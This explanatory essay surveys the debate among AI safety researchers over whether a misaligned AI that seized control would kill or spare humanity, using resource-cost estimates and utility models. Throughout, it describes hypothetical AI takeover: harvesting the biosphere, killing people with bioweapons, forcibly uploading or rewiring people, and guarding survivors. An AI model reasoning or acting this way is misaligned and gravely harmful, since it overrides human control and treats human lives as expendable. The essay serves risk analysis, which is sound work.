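# Human welfare under a misaligned AI that keeps humanity alive

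## What it means for a misaligned AI to keep humanity alive

Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI think that AI systems could one day take control of the world from people. It is not obvious that this would kill everyone, though most accounts of a takeover end that way. An AI that had taken over would control far more resources than it takes to keep eight billion people alive, and it might have some reason to leave them alone. People would then go on living in a world they no longer ran. An AI takeover therefore raises the questions of why anyone should assume it would kill everyone and how good life would be afterwards if it did not.

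This scenario is hypothetical. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. The article also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, which some people see as early versions of what they fear.

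### Misalignment, takeover and disempowerment

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ seriously from what its developers intended. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds the condition that no other human group controls the AI. Under this definition, a stolen model that faithfully serves the thief does not count as misaligned, even if it acts against its developers' wishes.

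Greenblatt defines an AI takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation. He excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, as long as the AIs mostly keep the deals. He also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humanity, such as software copies of human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

Disempowerment is a broader concept than extinction. Humans are disempowered when they permanently lose any real say over what happens to the world, whether they die out or live on as a powerless population. This can happen without an AI takeover. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* describes a group of humans using AI to seize power over everyone else, and a world that AI has made too complex for people to understand or steer. Bales sets both cases aside to study AI systems that actively seize power themselves.

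The human dictator is worth keeping separate because of what a dictator wants. People who stage coups generally need a population to rule, as one commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out, and an AI would not. (Greenblatt replied that this holds only sometimes: a regime that lives off mineral wealth needs very few of its citizens.)

At the other extreme, an AI holds all the power and uses it well. Economists sometimes call this a takeover too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses "AI takeover" for any situation in which AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere, even if humans handed over those decisions voluntarily to save money or keep up with competitors. Whether the AI's goals fit human flourishing is a separate branch of the paper's decision tree, and the best future it considers, called cornucopia, follows a takeover. In Greenblatt's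 narrower sense, the AI in charge is misaligned by definition, so any good that people get under its rule comes from something other than its developers' success in aligning it.

### The default argument for death

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that we should expect everyone to die even if the AI is truly indifferent to people rather than hostile. Whatever such an AI is trying to do, more energy and matter will let it do more, and sooner, and living things contain energy. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he had not rechecked, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day.

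Soares argues that a misaligned AI would harvest Earth even though the sun and the asteroids hold vastly more resources, because it can take all of them, and the biosphere is worth harvesting as long as it holds more energy than the harvest consumes. Taking only the sun would still kill people, because Earth would freeze once the AI had wrapped the sun in energy collectors or pulled it apart. Soares adds that a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Taking people apart seems easier to him than watching them forever.

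Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion is the most likely danger. The AI, or its successors, would build factories and power plants that build more of the same, until the expansion made the planet uninhabitable. It might boil the oceans, strip the biosphere for material or dismantle Earth altogether. In a reply to Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also finds it more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate and kill people as a by-product than that they would die because the AI captured the sun's energy.

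Growiec and Prettner write the same argument as a growth model. In the ordinary version a planner divides output, Y, between human consumption, C, and investment in new capital, K, so as to get the most utility out of C over time. Now put in the planner's place an AI that values some other good, C†. Its budget is

K̇ = Y − C† − δK

where K̇ is the growth of the capital stock and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Human consumption has vanished from the equation. A unit of food would leave less for C† or for machines, and it would add nothing to what the AI maximises, so the AI supplies none and the probability of human survival is zero. Getting the goal partly right may not help. In another of their cases the AI values some of what people consume but leaves out a necessity, such as fresh water, oxygen or a survivable temperature. The AI then cuts the necessity to its minimum, and people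 die while it diligently produces other things they want.

One weakness of the incidental-death scenario is that it assumes humans would be passive. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, argues that people would fight back, which makes incidental death from explosive industrialisation unlikely. He expects a takeover to end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction. In the takeover ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the AI spends about three months building around human settlements, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then deliberately kills the remaining people with biological weapons because they are too much of an obstacle to its use of land and resources.

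### What a small motive could change

Soares's critics mostly accept that his conclusion follows from his assumptions. Greenblatt, who thinks extinction is the less likely result of a takeover, agrees that everyone would die if the AIs held effectively all power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to spare them. The growth model's result also depends on human consumption having a weight of exactly zero. The effect of a very small positive weight would depend on the shape of the AI's preferences, which the model does not specify.

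Christiano objected that Soares had left out the part that matters. Sparing humanity would use so few of the AI's resources, he argued, that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh them. Soares answered that his post concerned only an utterly indifferent AI, and he added a statement at the top saying so. He granted that the full case for expecting death also needs the premise that the AI will probably not care about people at all. He accepts that premise because he thinks making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts after it reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls death overwhelmingly more likely and treats survival as a niche scenario.

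The debate is largely about small motives an AI might have for keeping humans alive. The simplest is slight care, meaning that the AI prefers human survival just enough to give up a tiny fraction of its resources for it, say a billionth. The AI might instead expect payment from someone else who wants humans alive, or follow laws and conventions that happen to protect them.

None of these reasons for keeping humanity alive would prevent every death. Greenblatt distinguishes deaths caused by industrial expansion from deaths that help the AI gain or keep power, and from deaths that occur because the AI wants to do something to people that amounts to killing them. Caring enough to devote a billionth of its resources to human survival could be enough to prevent the first kind, but would probably do little to prevent the other two. Christiano worries most about a war between AIs. A delay of a few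 days to protect people would barely affect an AI civilisation as a whole, but one of the combatants could lose most of what it was fighting for.

Soares cares little how the dispute is resolved, because he cares mainly about who shapes the future of the universe, and humans lose that control either way. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. Soares suspects they would change their minds if they thought about it. Until they do, what counts as being "killed" matters a good deal.

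### Who counts as alive

An AI that devotes as few resources as possible to people may keep them in whatever form requires the fewest, and those forms are the ones that least clearly count as survival. Greenblatt therefore defines death broadly. He counts a person as dead if the AI changes them without their informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as dying, or in a way that turns them into an extremely different person. He also counts a person as dead if the AI uploads them (scans their brain and runs it as software) without their consent and they would object on reflection. An upload is not a death if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it after thinking it over.

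Extinction then means that the takeover causes every human in this universe to be dead, in that sense, within 300 years. Humans whom the AI later simulates from scratch, with no real connection to people now living, do not count as survivors. It is also not extinction if humanity makes an informed choice to die out or to change itself into something very inhuman. Oddly, because of the 300-year limit, an AI that looked after humanity for four centuries and then destroyed it would not have caused extinction under this definition.

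Humanity could also avoid extinction even if almost everyone died. An estimate published in *Scientific American* is that a pathogen lethal to 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The survival share, the expected fraction of people alive at the takeover whom it does not kill, would then be one in ten thousand. The survivors would also need the AI to spare them. In *AI 2027*, drones hunt down the last people in bunkers and submarines. Greenblatt describes a case in which the AI deliberately keeps people alive by moving them into shelters before it destroys the biosphere. He counts them as alive, which seems right.

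It is harder to say whether people survive being uploaded without their consent. Suppose the AI scans everyone by force, and most of the uploads, living in comfortable surroundings, say they are glad of it. By Greenblatt's test, they have survived. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought this too generous. The AI might have made people choose between death, a shelter and an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. Most would pick the upload, but the commenter called that ambiguous consent at best, and argued that most people, given their current beliefs, would consider a forced upload closer to death than to survival. Another reader said many religious people would find the prospect more frightening than dying. Philosophers disagree about uploading, but more of them regard it as death than as survival.

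Greenblatt conceded that uploading people without their informed consent is a messy case, but said that counting every such upload as a death would barely change his estimates. He expects an AI that keeps people alive to do so largely because of what those people want, and keeping their bodies alive takes only slightly more resources than uploading them. If he is right about the motive, the objection should have little effect on his estimates. An AI that kept humans as curiosities, or to sell them, would have less reason to get their consent.

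Brain scans that are never run are easier to classify. The AI in *AI 2027* stores scans of its victims' brains "for future study or revival". A commenter argued that a paused upload is as good as dead unless something leads the AI to run it, and Greenblatt agreed that an upload that never runs counts as a death. He added that running a few uploads takes so few resources that any motive at all should be enough. A scan revived after a thousand years in storage is hard to classify under a definition with a 300-year limit.

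An AI might also keep people alive but alter them to be content. Greenblatt counts it as death if the AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. His test for uploads requires this, because it relies on what a person would say on reflection, and an AI that could rewrite the person could get any answer it liked. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any humans an AI did want to preserve would likely be edited. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another of the book's supplements, they compare this with conservationists, who might well edit child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites out of nature if they could. Soares has said that he would not count an AI as having spared humanity if it replaced people with some optimised facsimile. In *AI 2027*'s version, the humans are dead, and engineered creatures, related to them roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in imitation offices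 and approve of everything they see.

Greenblatt writes that it should make little difference to most people's actions whether they expect an AI takeover to kill a quarter of humanity or nine tenths of it. The difference matters more to economists who weigh the risks of AI against faster growth, because they add up the welfare of the people affected and need a value for what a catastrophe leaves behind. They usually give it the same value as death. Growiec and Prettner group human extinction and permanent disempowerment together as "AI doom" and assume that utility drops to zero when people die. They count the years that people enjoy before a delayed extinction, but they assign no separate value to a human population that lives on indefinitely under a misaligned AI. If those lives are worth more than nothing, such models overstate how bad a takeover would be, and a planner who relied on them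 would reject some gambles on AI that the same reasoning would accept if it counted those lives.

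## What sparing humans would cost the AI

Arguments that an AI might spare people usually start from how few of its resources this would take. Published guesses range from about a trillionth to a billionth. Keeping people alive could take energy, material or time from an AI, and time matters most if it has ambitions beyond the Solar System.

### Sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as it could get might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if the collectors orbit separately. To keep Earth warm it would have to leave a gap. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R at a distance d, so its share of the sunlight is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

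πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, compares asking an AI to spare that light to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault can easily afford it but will refuse unless he has some reason to agree.

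People could survive on much less than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts the sunlight reaching Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 250,000 times as much. On Arnault's scale, powering everyone's body would cost about three hundredths of a cent. Crops waste most of the light that falls on them, and people use energy for much besides staying alive, but even the 12 trillion watts that Ord says humanity now controls would cost half a cent.

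Leaving the gap is harder than the fraction suggests. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another of the online supplements to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that collectors closer to the Sun than Earth must orbit faster than Earth does, so the AI would have to coordinate them to keep the gap aligned with the planet. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI could probably solve both problems, with effort.

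An AI that expected to spread to other galaxies would lose very little by leaving Earth its sunlight. By Ord's figures, a civilisation setting out from Earth could reach 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of starlight in total, and Earth's sunlight is five parts in 10³⁰ of that. Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, noted in the discussion of Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that people often cite this loss, but that it doesn't begin until the AI can build around the Sun. The larger losses come earlier, while the AI is still expanding from Earth.

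### Delay

The AI's first factories, power plants and launch sites would probably be on Earth. Having to keep the planet livable would slow its early industrial growth, because it could not boil the oceans to cool its computers and would have to be more careful about turning the ground into space probes.

If that industry grows exponentially, a slower start amounts to a delay. Suppose it doubles every month, and sparing people means starting with an eighth of the capacity the AI would otherwise have had. If growth afterwards is just as fast, the industry reaches any given size three doublings, or three months, late. Faster doubling would shorten the delay. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth habitable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. He added that the delay would be hours or days if AI became overwhelmingly powerful almost at once, which he finds implausible. *Notes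 on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Greenblatt thinks this slowdown is the main disadvantage to the AI of keeping people physically alive.

Time is valuable to a patient AI because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Galaxies beyond a certain distance are receding so fast that nothing leaving Earth now could ever catch them, even at the speed of light. Ord calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. On a map that stretches along with space, the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so

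share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) = 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion a year, or about three galaxies. A month's delay therefore loses one part in 60 billion, roughly a quarter of a galaxy. An AI would have to wait about five years to lose a billionth of what it could have reached.

Other counts of the galaxies differ. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, estimates that about four billion could be colonised, and Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* puts the yearly loss at 160 billion stars, enough for one major galaxy. These differences hardly affect the fraction lost, which depends on the size of the region, not the number of galaxies in it. If the AI's ships are slower, they reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that delay puts about the same proportion of them out of reach at any speed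 of at least 2 per cent of the speed of light.

The calculation depends on the expansion continuing to accelerate. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) says that such a limit exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates, and Ord mentions some evidence against the standard model, which predicts this acceleration. Without it, waiting would not put galaxies permanently out of reach, although stars would still burn fuel in the meantime. A cruder argument gives a similar answer without these details. It comes from an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, about the value lost by delaying the use of the universe's resources. The argument there is that because the cosmos has lasted about ten billion years, one should not expect natural processes to destroy more than about a ten-billionth of its value each year.

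In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that the relative loss is what matters, and that it gives humanity no reason to rush. Making the ships faster by one part in five billion would offset the loss from waiting a year. Likewise, if a patient AI had useful work to do before launching, such as improving its probes, it might lose nothing from some of the time it spent sparing people.

### From uploads to a preserved Earth

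How much the AI has to slow down depends on what it is trying to keep. Greenblatt ranks three options by how much the AI would give up. His figures are guesses from notes he calls low-effort. The last column of the table converts his figures into time at Ord's rate.

| What the AI keeps | Share of its resources | Delay that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| People as uploads only | About a trillionth, perhaps less | Just under two days |
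| People's bodies, in shelters | More than uploads, less than a preserved Earth | Between the two |
| Earth in livable condition | Probably under a billionth | Under five years |

Uploading people takes the fewest resources because the AI can scan them and then use the planet however it wants. Shelters also free up the planet, but building them could be a large project early on. A commenter on *The Sun is big* observed that in an economy that is dismantling Earth, oxygen and food are no longer freely available and take a lot of resources to manufacture. Preserving Earth avoids this because the planet already supplies them, but it restricts the AI's industry most.

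Christiano had earlier estimated that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans, the same range. An AI whose motive to spare humans was at the weak end of that range would have reason to upload people even if they wanted to keep their bodies and their planet.

The AI would also have to stop the survivors from causing trouble, which Soares thought harder than killing them. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to this and keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it far below one in a billion. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the exchange, suggested assigning each person several superintelligent AI guards, which could also run the humans' habitat. He thought the guards' upkeep would not be large compared with the energy people's bodies use. This is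 plausible for an AI that already has machines everywhere, but less so for one that has only just taken over.

### Whether a billionth is small

One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that Greenblatt had moved from "slight caring" to a slight percentage of resources without justifying the step. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is still 20 galaxies, and if preserving Earth requires giving up even one, the AI loses something like a hundred billion stars.

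Greenblatt replied that an AI with slight care, in his sense, would still give up a tiny share of its resources after discovering that it was extremely rich. He agreed that an AI could prefer a world with humans but want an extra galaxy more. The size of the loss therefore settles little without knowing how the AI values its resources. If its values add up galaxy by galaxy, it would accept a year's delay only if saving people mattered more to it than three galaxies. If it sets aside shares of its resources for different things, the same delay takes a fifth of a billionth of the total. Which kind of preferences an AI would have depends on its motives and can't be inferred from astronomy.

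Humans might not be the only candidates for such a favour. Another commenter on *The Sun is big* pointed out that Arnault could not give everyone $77 without spending a large part of his fortune, whereas the AI needs to spare only one Earth. Someone else replied in the voice of a distant successor to today's models, asking why humans should get an Earth when every earlier AI in the line could claim one too. A million claims, each for a billionth of the AI's resources, would take up a thousandth of them. This would worry an AI that felt bound to treat all such claims alike, but it is hard to see why it would worry one that happened to care about humans in particular.

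Sparing humans would also take some organising. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even those that need few resources, because someone still has to organise them. An AI with a very slight preference for human survival might likewise never act on it. He considers this possible but unlikely, since an AI running a huge industrial expansion may be better placed than people to look after small things.

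### When the price goes up

All the figures so far assume an AI that is patient, secure and free of rivals. An impatient AI would lose far more by waiting. If it discounts the future at a rate r per year, a delay of t years loses it a share 1 − e^(−rt) of the value it expects. At 1 per cent a year, a one-month delay loses about one part in 1,200, which is some 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt suggests that a slight motive to spare humans might not be enough once a month's delay loses the AI more than a millionth of what it wants. That is a discount rate of only about 0.001 per cent a year, so an AI far more patient than any human investor could still be too impatient to wait. Such an AI would also care mainly about resources it could use soon, and Earth makes up a much larger share of those than of the reachable universe.

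Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they want may have lost its value by the time a takeover is complete, and they have more reason to accept a deal from humans instead. This argument applies to a very impatient AI, but one that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year would lose little by spending three years on a takeover, and would still want to avoid a month's delay afterwards. It might put people in shelters instead of preserving Earth, if shelters delayed its industry less.

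Sparing humans would set an AI back further if it were competing with other AIs. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one holds back for a month to protect people. From then on it is half the size of its rival. If they eventually divide everything in proportion to their size, it gets a third instead of a half, so it loses a sixth of the total. Had both held back for the same month, each would have lost only one part in 60 billion of its share. Greenblatt therefore counts a race as an exception only when the AIs cannot coordinate. An agreement would have to cover all of them, because any AI that kept building would still heat the oceans. Soares, usually the pessimist in these exchanges, does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

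An AI that has won, or nearly won, may still have something to fear from people, who might launch missiles, sabotage its machines or build a competing AI. If leaving them alive raises its chance of losing everything by one in a million, the expected loss is a millionth of everything, a thousand times Greenblatt's upper bound for preserving Earth. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion of Matolcsi's post that each year the AI delays converting Earth is another year in which someone could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could strike. If that risk were one in a million, the expected loss from a year's delay would be about 5,000 times the loss of the galaxies the AI gave up by waiting.

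Matolcsi accepted that a takeover could be very violent until the AI was able to stop anyone building a rival, but he could not see why hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important part of it. Greenblatt adds that killing many people early on could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI able to gain power gradually might do better to avoid it. These are reasons to doubt that killing everyone is necessary, but they do not show that sparing everyone would take few resources at that stage. Greenblatt has said that getting an AI to change its takeover plans would take much more than one part in ten million of its resources, and that sparing people would take the most during the takeover and just after it. The AI is also least able to guard people efficiently in that period.

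Finally, an AI might regard all matter as material for computers. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimated how much computation an AI would give up by keeping a person alive. The commenter assumed that a kilogram of matter could perform 10³⁵ operations a second, and that a minimally comfortable life takes equipment and supplies weighing 100 times as much as the person. An 80-kilogram person would then need 8,000 kilograms of matter, which could otherwise perform nearly 10³⁹ operations a second. The commenter equated one second of that computation with about three billion years of work by all the computers now in existence, and concluded that an AI would not keep humans in their bodies.

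The number is so large because the AI's computers would be so powerful, but they would be just as powerful everywhere else, so sparing humans would still take only a tiny fraction of its resources. Eight billion people at 8,000 kilograms each would use 6.4 × 10¹³ kilograms, about three parts in 10¹⁷ of the mass of the Sun. Greenblatt concedes, however, that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans alive, because it would get nothing in return for even that small amount. He doubts that every advanced mind would be like that, and notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

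### What the AI gives up and what people receive

If the AI leaves a gap in its collectors, one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output goes to Earth instead, giving people more than 10,000 times the power they use today. But if it waits a month so that people can stay on Earth, it loses about a quarter of a galaxy, which drifts out of reach rather than going to humans.

An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could therefore treat people in very different ways. It could use the whole amount on a five-year delay and leave people with the planet they already had. It could instead keep them in shelters, lose almost no time, and later give them 20 galaxies. Or it could decide that the shelters were enough and keep the rest. Greenblatt's and Christiano's fractions measure how much the AI gives up, so dividing them by eight billion does not show how much each person would receive.

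## Whether an AI would care slightly about humans

An AI that could keep people alive with a billionth of its resources would still need a reason to do so. The simplest reason is that it has a slight preference for keeping them alive. Christiano argued for expecting this in the comments on two of Soares's posts, *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argues in the second post that an AI won't value the flourishing of other minds unless somebody manages to make it do so.

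### Christiano's argument

Christiano argues that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that almost any preference about humans would outweigh the loss. Suppose killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by one trillionth. An AI willing to give up two trillionths to see people live will spare them, and one that wants them dead even slightly will kill them regardless of how useful their atoms are. We can therefore infer very little about what the AI will do from how much energy the biosphere holds.

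Christiano then argues that an AI could plausibly have a preference for human survival, which he loosely calls kindness. He means respect for what existing weak creatures want. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense wants the actual cows to get what they want, whereas someone who merely likes how cows look might replace them with better-looking ones. Christiano thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to this kind of kindness toward weak creatures. A trillionth would be about $100 a year for the whole species, and people would willingly spend more than that on many things, including gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

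Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to examine, and they are far kinder than the argument requires. Christiano sees several ways AIs could also end up kind. They learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and training rewards them for being kind to humans, or at least for seeming kind. Their preferences are also likely to be messy, which gives them more chances to include some kindness. If a mind's preferences had a thousand independent parts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was kind, compared with 0.1 per cent if the parts were either all kind or all unkind.

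Christiano concludes that nobody is justified in being almost certain that an AI wouldn't care even slightly about humans. This is a weaker claim than predicting that it would care. His critics mostly dispute his inference from humans to AIs.

### Whether humans are a fair sample

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from an unusual history. By Christiano's count, he lists about ten causes, including people's need to trade favours, their inability to keep exact track of debts and kinship, and their use of empathy to understand one another. Christiano replied that so many causes make humans look less exceptional than a single unusual cause would. If ten separate things each made people somewhat kinder, another kind of mind would probably have its own ten, and the differences would tend to average out.

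The case for expecting slight care about humans is stronger for aliens than for AIs, whose origins are stranger, so a lot depends on what training does. Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, which selected people for eating well and having children. People later invented ice cream and condoms, which satisfy their evolved desires without serving those ends. Rewarding an AI for kind behaviour could similarly make it want something that accompanied kindness only during training. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to AIs but not to humans, whose kindness outlasted the conditions that produced it.

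He was more persuaded by Yudkowsky's point that evolution mostly shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness is a handicap in that training, enough training will eventually remove it. Competition among AIs after a takeover could have the same effect. But a preference that takes up a trillionth of an AI's resources is hardly a handicap, and an AI could compete as hard as any rival and act on the preference once the competition was over.

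### Caring in the right way

In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares explained why he thinks making an AI care a little about humans is almost as hard as aligning it fully. There are a great many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and most would not do humans much good. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived. It might go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests, or what they would want after long reflection. It would have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. Soares thinks people settle such questions in one peculiar way and an AI would probably settle them differently.

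Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that deals with slight care, distinguish an AI that has some human values from one that gives the full set of human values a small weight. Their example is an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. They don't expect anyone to get that close to human values, but they use the example to argue that one missing value could ruin the result, however large a share of resources went into it.

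Christiano thought this made kindness sound far more demanding than it is. He argued that if you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you try something else. He asked Soares to imagine humans meeting a weaker species that could talk to them and had preferences about as consistent as ours. Some utilitarians might "help" that species in a way it considered as bad as murder, but he thought most people would ask it first, which doesn't require a theory of ideal preferences.

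After the exchange, Soares said he gave slightly more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep existing people alive but warp them, rather than kill them. He put the chance of this at no less than one in a thousand. He still worried about creatures agreeing to each step of a change and ending up in a state they would have refused at the start.

Habryka objected that the AI might not keep the idea of kindness as it reflected. People once cared about gods who lived in the sky, and their descendants stopped because they no longer found the idea useful, not because they decided to be cruel to those gods. A superintelligence might come to see "the preferences of existing weak agents" in the same way and care about some idealised creature instead. He suspected that, after enough reflection, he too would give no special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022. Greenblatt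 replied that this seemed to imply that humans who reflected for long enough would use the resources that keep people alive for something else, even if those people wanted to live. He found that implausible. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has observed any mind reflect for that long.

One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that an AI might absorb respect for other beings' boundaries from human culture, which would avoid many of these difficulties. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone but have no reason to create more or improve their lives. It would not need to work out what is good for people. However, it would have to regard heating the oceans as crossing a boundary, or people would still die.

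### What the Arnault analogy shows

Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who won't give a stranger $77 of his $170 billion. In follow-up remarks that MIRI published with the essay, Yudkowsky says he was answering people who think the size of the Solar System makes Earth safe even from an AI that does not care about it. The comparison looks like a direct answer to Christiano, but Christiano can agree with it, because he never claimed that an AI with no preference for sparing humans would spare them just because doing so takes few resources.

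Yudkowsky also argues that an AI scattering billionths of its resources at random among all conceivable causes would almost certainly give humanity nothing. He compares it to Arnault giving $77 to one thing after another at random. Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and far more than 2.2 billion things cost $77, so any particular one would almost certainly get nothing.

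An AI's preferences would depend on its history rather than being drawn evenly from everything conceivable. Humans built it, wrote most of what it learned from, judged its behaviour, and were the ones it had to defeat. Christiano thinks a mind could come in many ways to care slightly, positively or negatively, about a civilisation with that place in its history. If so, humans would rank high among the things the AI cares about. How much that helps them depends on how the AI uses that ranking to make decisions.

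### Shares and rankings

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared peaches with apples to point out that someone can value a second-best option and still choose none of it. If a shopper values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, a hundred peaches are worth $500 to them, and swapping one for an apple lowers the total to $495.05. The shopper would still choose only peaches if they were choosing a million pieces of fruit.

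The same thing happens to an AI that ranks the possible uses of each unit of resources and picks the best. Suppose it divides a total R between its main goal, which gets x, and humans, who get y. Its utility is

U = x + wy

where w is the weight on humans. As long as w is below 1, moving a unit from the main goal to humans always lowers U, so humans get nothing. It makes no difference whether w is a billionth or 0.99.

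Now suppose that each extra unit matters less to the AI the more it has already put to the same use:

U = (1 − w) ln x + w ln y

The division is best when the last unit does as much good in either use, so (1 − w)/x = w/y, which gives y = wR. An AI that puts a billionth of its weight on humans gives them a billionth of its resources, whether it has one star or 20 billion galaxies. This is the kind of care Greenblatt and Christiano mean.

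Economists measure how quickly extra resources lose their value with a number called the curvature of utility, γ. It is 0 in the peach formula and 1 in the logarithmic one, and it can also fall in between. If γ is the same for resources used for humans and for the main goal, and the weight on humans, w, is small compared with a weight of 1 on the main goal, humans get about w^(1/γ) of the resources. The table shows the result for a weight of a billionth, assuming a hundred billion stars per galaxy.

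| Curvature γ | Share for humans | Out of 20 billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁸ | About 2,000 stars |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 20 galaxies |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | About 600,000 galaxies |

With a curvature of 0.1, humans' share would have less mass than an electron. So the same slight weight on humans can give them almost any share, depending on the curvature of the AI's preferences, which has nothing to do with humans.

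The formulas assume that the AI can divide its resources as finely as it likes, but delaying to keep people alive on Earth causes a single large loss. An AI with γ = 0 might care about humans in an ordinary sense and still refuse to give up a quarter of a galaxy for them. Another commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expected most AIs to prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, because humans are prominent in training data. The same AIs might still prefer one more solar system of computing hardware to one with people in it.

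An AI can also care enough to give humans only a fixed amount of resources. If its utility is x + k ln y, where x is what it keeps and y is what humans get, it gives humans k units however rich it becomes. Waiting loses a fraction of everything the AI could reach, so the more it expected to own, the less willing it would be to wait.

Nobody knows which kind of care an AI would have. The peach commenter thought that shares describe both people and parliament-like minds quite well. If each member of a parliament controls part of the budget, a member with a billionth of the votes can spend a billionth of the money, even if every member buys only its favourite thing. Christiano similarly suggests treating a mind as an economy of smaller agents and asking what fraction of them are kind. But the commenter thought that shares poorly describe systems produced by reinforcement learning, which strengthens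 whatever behaviour earns reward. Another reader argued that a mind this insensitive to scale would be much less capable. Greenblatt did not find it obvious that every advanced mind would value each extra galaxy as much as the last.

Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI gives a reason to expect something closer to a ranking. Suppose training leaves an AI with a hundred goals, most of them easy to satisfy. If just one can always be served slightly better with a little more energy, the AI has a use for all the available sunlight. In the formulas, the AI gives a single goal with γ = 0 every unit that wouldn't add more value if spent on another goal. Yudkowsky adds that an AI content with "good enough" might build a successor that isn't, if that were easiest. Both arguments assume that the AI adds up its goals and maximises the total. An AI that ruled out killing people, like the one that respects boundaries,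 would not make this calculation.

An AI that cares slightly about humans might also choose to preserve them and then not follow through. The peach commenter imagined a model that picks its options partly at random, favouring those it values more. Such a model might pick "preserve Earth" once in a hundred quick choices. But preserving Earth is a long project, and at each stage the model could switch to something it likes better. If it had to make the same choice three times, Earth would survive one time in a million.

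### Other tiny preferences

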